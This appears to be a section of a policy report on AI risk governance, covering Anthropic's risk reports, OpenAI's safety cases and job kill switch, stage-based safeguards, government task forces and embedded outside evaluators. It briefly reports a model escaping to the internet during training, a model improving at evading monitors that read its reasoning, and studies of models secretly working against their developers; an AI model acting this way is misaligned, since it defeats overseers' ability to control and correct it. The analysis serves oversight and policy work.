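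Anthropic's first two reports show what this kind of document can miss and what it can correct. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the February report did not identify any risk from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The filters were off on those platforms. A setting meant for employees had disabled both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked, so nothing in the logs looked wrong.

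After finding the fault, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to recheck about 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams and that all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff who read those 62 found no clearly malicious use. According to Clubic, Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible" and added that other undiscovered problems of the same kind had become more likely.

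The August disclosure is good evidence that Risk Reports make errors visible, but weaker evidence that writing them uncovers errors, since it isn't clear that work on a report led to the discovery. The first report also had the relevant blind spot, and even a careful overall rating can't account for an area nobody has examined.

Outside review is meant to help here. Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

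Anthropic also had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review the same section. According to Clubic, the model had access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, confidential documents and source code, and finished in 24 minutes. It could therefore check the section against far more material than the human reviewers could. Its review found the section honest overall but described one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. The review was not independent, because the model was assessing the case for trusting models like itself.

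Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses (Anthropic change log, 2026). This takes one decision away from the managers whose work is under review. The reports take specialists a lot of time, and the misalignment section and its appendix alone run to more than sixty pages. Vaughan's finding about NASA, that more documents can mean less reading, also applies to boards and trustees.

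### OpenAI's safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring offshore oil operators to produce them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator, not the inspector, has to set out the hazards and show that the controls are good enough.

Safety cases reverse what happens when evidence is missing. Under a capability threshold, a model passes unless a test or an expert gives the company reason to think that the model has crossed it, so a harm that nobody has assessed doesn't stop the model. Under a safety case, work can't go ahead until somebody has argued that it is safe and somebody else has accepted the argument, so an unassessed harm leaves a gap in the argument.

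OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will one day amount to full safety cases, its "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities keep emerging as models improve.

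By November the company had built part of the idea into its systems. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identity number from a central system called Control Room, and the software that runs the model checks that number before producing any output. If a monitor decides that a job should stop, Control Room refuses further requests, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

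OpenAI hasn't published the names of the people who approve the cases, but a job now needs someone's approval. The company's domain thresholds don't require approval for a risk that falls outside those domains.

OpenAI's guidelines would not cover the three-part plot, because they apply to reinforcement learning and leave out internal use and release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They deal with models that escape, cheat or hide what they are doing, whereas the plotters are ordinary customers of a finished product.

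A safety case for release might require OpenAI to defend the claim that a new model makes no mass-casualty attack more than ten times as likely to succeed. A reviewer could then present the plot, with its invented rise from 1 in 1,000 to 27 in 1,000, and the company would have to dispute the estimate, block one of the steps or drop the claim. Showing that each domain had stayed below its threshold would not be enough, because the claim is about attacks. The reviewer would still have to think of the plot, so a release case would work best alongside a standing search for such plots.

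Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, since it had flown for decades, and had overlooked serious hazards. A developer with a launch date is similarly tempted to argue for the conclusion it wants.

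OpenAI hasn't published what its safety cases cost, but it has described the cost of the wider tightening that includes them. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that meeting the new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. After a model in training got onto the internet on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. With the two-week pause in August, this brought the interruption to 25 days in about two months. Both pauses were responses to incidents and a capability finding, so the total is weak evidence of what the safety cases themselves cost.

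### Protection by stage

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented a new description of the company's safeguards, which follows a model from research to internal use to public release and gives each stage its own main protection.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing systems | Containment in isolated environments |
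| Internal use | OpenAI's staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| Release | Customers | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale |

The danger changes as a model gains more access. OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet during training. Once staff start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, technical limits and real-time monitoring. The company expects that requiring stronger evidence during training will slow releases.

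Organising by stage helps most with harm a model does by itself. The people protecting a training run can stop an escape without first deciding whether it belongs to the cyber team or the alignment team. Uncertainty about that was part of the problem in the July attack on Hugging Face.

There is some evidence that the new monitoring works. OpenAI tested it on the records of the July incident, but this was an easy test because the designers had already studied what happened. The September escape is better evidence because it was new. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the model had already reached the internet by then.

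Only the last stage, release, matters for the three-part plot, because that is where OpenAI guards against malicious customers. Much of its protection there still depends on recognising a dangerous subject. OpenAI also still uses the categories alongside the stages. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, it rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It rated only Astra High in self-improvement, as thezvi describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Nobody rated what either model could do with those abilities combined.

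The same release exposed a weakness in the layers. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI relies on monitoring at every stage, so a weakness like this affects all of them.

### A central risk function with independent audit

Banks and many other large firms divide responsibility for risk among three groups. The people who run a business unit own its risks. A central risk function sets common methods, adds up the exposures and challenges the units' judgements. Internal auditors check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs and report to the board. This is the usual way to put enterprise-wide risk management into practice.

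An AI developer could copy the arrangement. The central function would keep a register of severe harms, with a person's name beside each one. The cyber team would still own the tests for cyber ability, but the three-part plot would have its own entry. The central function could ask the cyber, chemistry and investigations teams for the evidence it needed. Auditors would look for entries with no name and harms listed for a year without a test, but they probably wouldn't think of the plot themselves.

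The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to divide up responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the risk management system is adequate. The owners should be senior enough to act. A company can meet these requirements with a chief risk officer, a board committee and an internal audit team, but the Code allows other structures. Companies' documents on how they have met the requirements go to the AI Office, not to the public.

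The main difficulty with a central function is staffing, because it must either rely on the subject teams' reports or compete with those teams for the same few specialists. The best evidence for having one is still the supervisors' 2008 comparison of banks and securities firms, and nobody has published a comparable result for AI companies.

### Task forces, institutes and the EU Code

Governments have the same problem of divided expertise, and secrecy makes it worse. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department set up the TRAINS task force (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring the relevant agencies together. The department's AI safety institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chaired it. The members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They covered subjects including nuclear and radiological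 security, cyber, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The last two would cover some of the routes to harm that developers' frameworks leave out.

A task force like this could run tests that no company can. Staff from the Energy Department's laboratories, for example, can test a model on classified nuclear questions, which OpenAI says it can't fully study by itself. If the members planned the exercise together, one agency could assess the break-in in the three-part plot and another the material, using the same model and the same imagined attackers, and the group could then rate the whole plot. If each agency instead ran its own test and sent the others a summary, the agencies would repeat the developers' division of labour inside government.

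The task force brings together staff from different agencies, but it doesn't own any risk, because it has no power of its own to stop a company from releasing a model. No joint assessment of a particular model has become widely known, though much of the work would be classified, so the lack of public results is weak evidence of how much the group has done. The participants' time is also scarce, because few people have both a security clearance and a good understanding of language models, and their own agencies want them as well.

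The UK AI Security Institute arranges most of its published results by subject, but two of its lines of work cut across subjects. Its researchers test whether users can break a model's safeguards, and a single flaw may let users get help with both a cyberattack and a chemical weapon. In February 2025 the institute also announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The team starts from what criminals do, which is closer to how a real plot works than a list of scientific fields is. However, its announced first concerns included fraud and child sexual abuse, not mass-casualty attacks. The institute can warn a developer about a combined danger, but the developer decides what to do.

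The EU's Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for the four systemic risks it names and for any others they identify. If a signatory judged the three-part plot to be a systemic risk, it would have to make a manager responsible for the whole risk, which neither of the other two government measures could bring about. But each signatory makes that judgement itself, and as far as outsiders can tell, no company has yet added a risk to its list this way.

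### Embedded outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially.

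According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly.

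Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in that tier, did a pilot review of the previous report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. These reviews begin to address the complaint that no outsider had assessed those risks.

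OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as a pilot. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their makers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
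- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and may later test the company's monitors.
- Transluce, a research group that builds tools for examining AI systems, has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none has access to the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers the company had recently dismissed. Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was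 necessary, given Altman's promise.

The terms governing assessors' conversations with OpenAI employees have drawn particular criticism. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an employee outside an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argues in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that interviews with staff are how outsiders find a company's blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

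For harms that cross domains, the scope of outside evaluators' work matters more than their access. Apollo and Transluce are looking at alignment, as is METR in its work at OpenAI. SecureBio is looking at chemical and biological weapons at Anthropic. The companies have divided the outsiders' work in much the same way as their own. None of these projects would test the three-part plot, in which an obedient model helps malicious people with three different subjects.

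METR's team at Anthropic has the best chance of noticing this gap. With access like that of the company's risk assessors, the team could ask who would be responsible for such a plan and publish the answer if nobody was. It couldn't make anyone take the job. METR also has limited staff and is working inside both companies at once, and it would have to take time from misalignment, the subject it knows best.

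Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack after it happened and gave the public details that the company's own account could not have established as credibly. It is too early to judge whether embedded teams notice dangers in advance, or whether the companies act on what they find, because Apollo's four months run into 2027.

Developers that invite reviewers risk losing secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, but a reviewer may need information that a company regards as a trade secret to judge a risk. Evaluators have a different problem, because the companies choose them and can decline to invite them back.

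### Maynard's tools for unowned risks

Andrew Maynard's proposal is the only one that starts from orphan risks, which are those that existing safety teams don't cover. In his paper on Future of Being Human, he suggests redefining risk as a threat to value, meaning anything people care about and could lose, and using "lightweight tools" to find owners for orphan risks.

Maynard developed the approach, which he calls risk innovation, at Arizona State University before the current frameworks existed. One of its tools is a planning exercise that takes only hours and needs no laboratory. An organisation's staff write down what matters most to the organisation, its investors, its customers and the communities around it. They then pick a few neglected risks that threaten those things and decide on a small next step for each.

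The wider definition of risk would help most with harms that a count of deaths leaves out. Fair elections are valuable to a community even if nobody dies when they are undermined, so a company that used the exercise would be unlikely to overlook manipulation. The new definition adds little for the three-part plot, since mass killing is a risk under any definition. The final step, in which the staff have to decide what happens next, might help more there. They could write "ask the chemistry lead to rate the whole plan by March", which would make one person responsible for assessing it.

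Maynard designed the exercise for ordinary companies, and the tools don't estimate how likely a harm is or how much a model contributes to it. An AI company would still need its specialists for that. It would also need to give the person named in the plan the authority to ask for tests, and perhaps to delay a release, or naming someone would have little effect. No large AI developer is known to have tried the exercise, so there is no evidence yet about whether it would find anything that the companies' own teams have missed.
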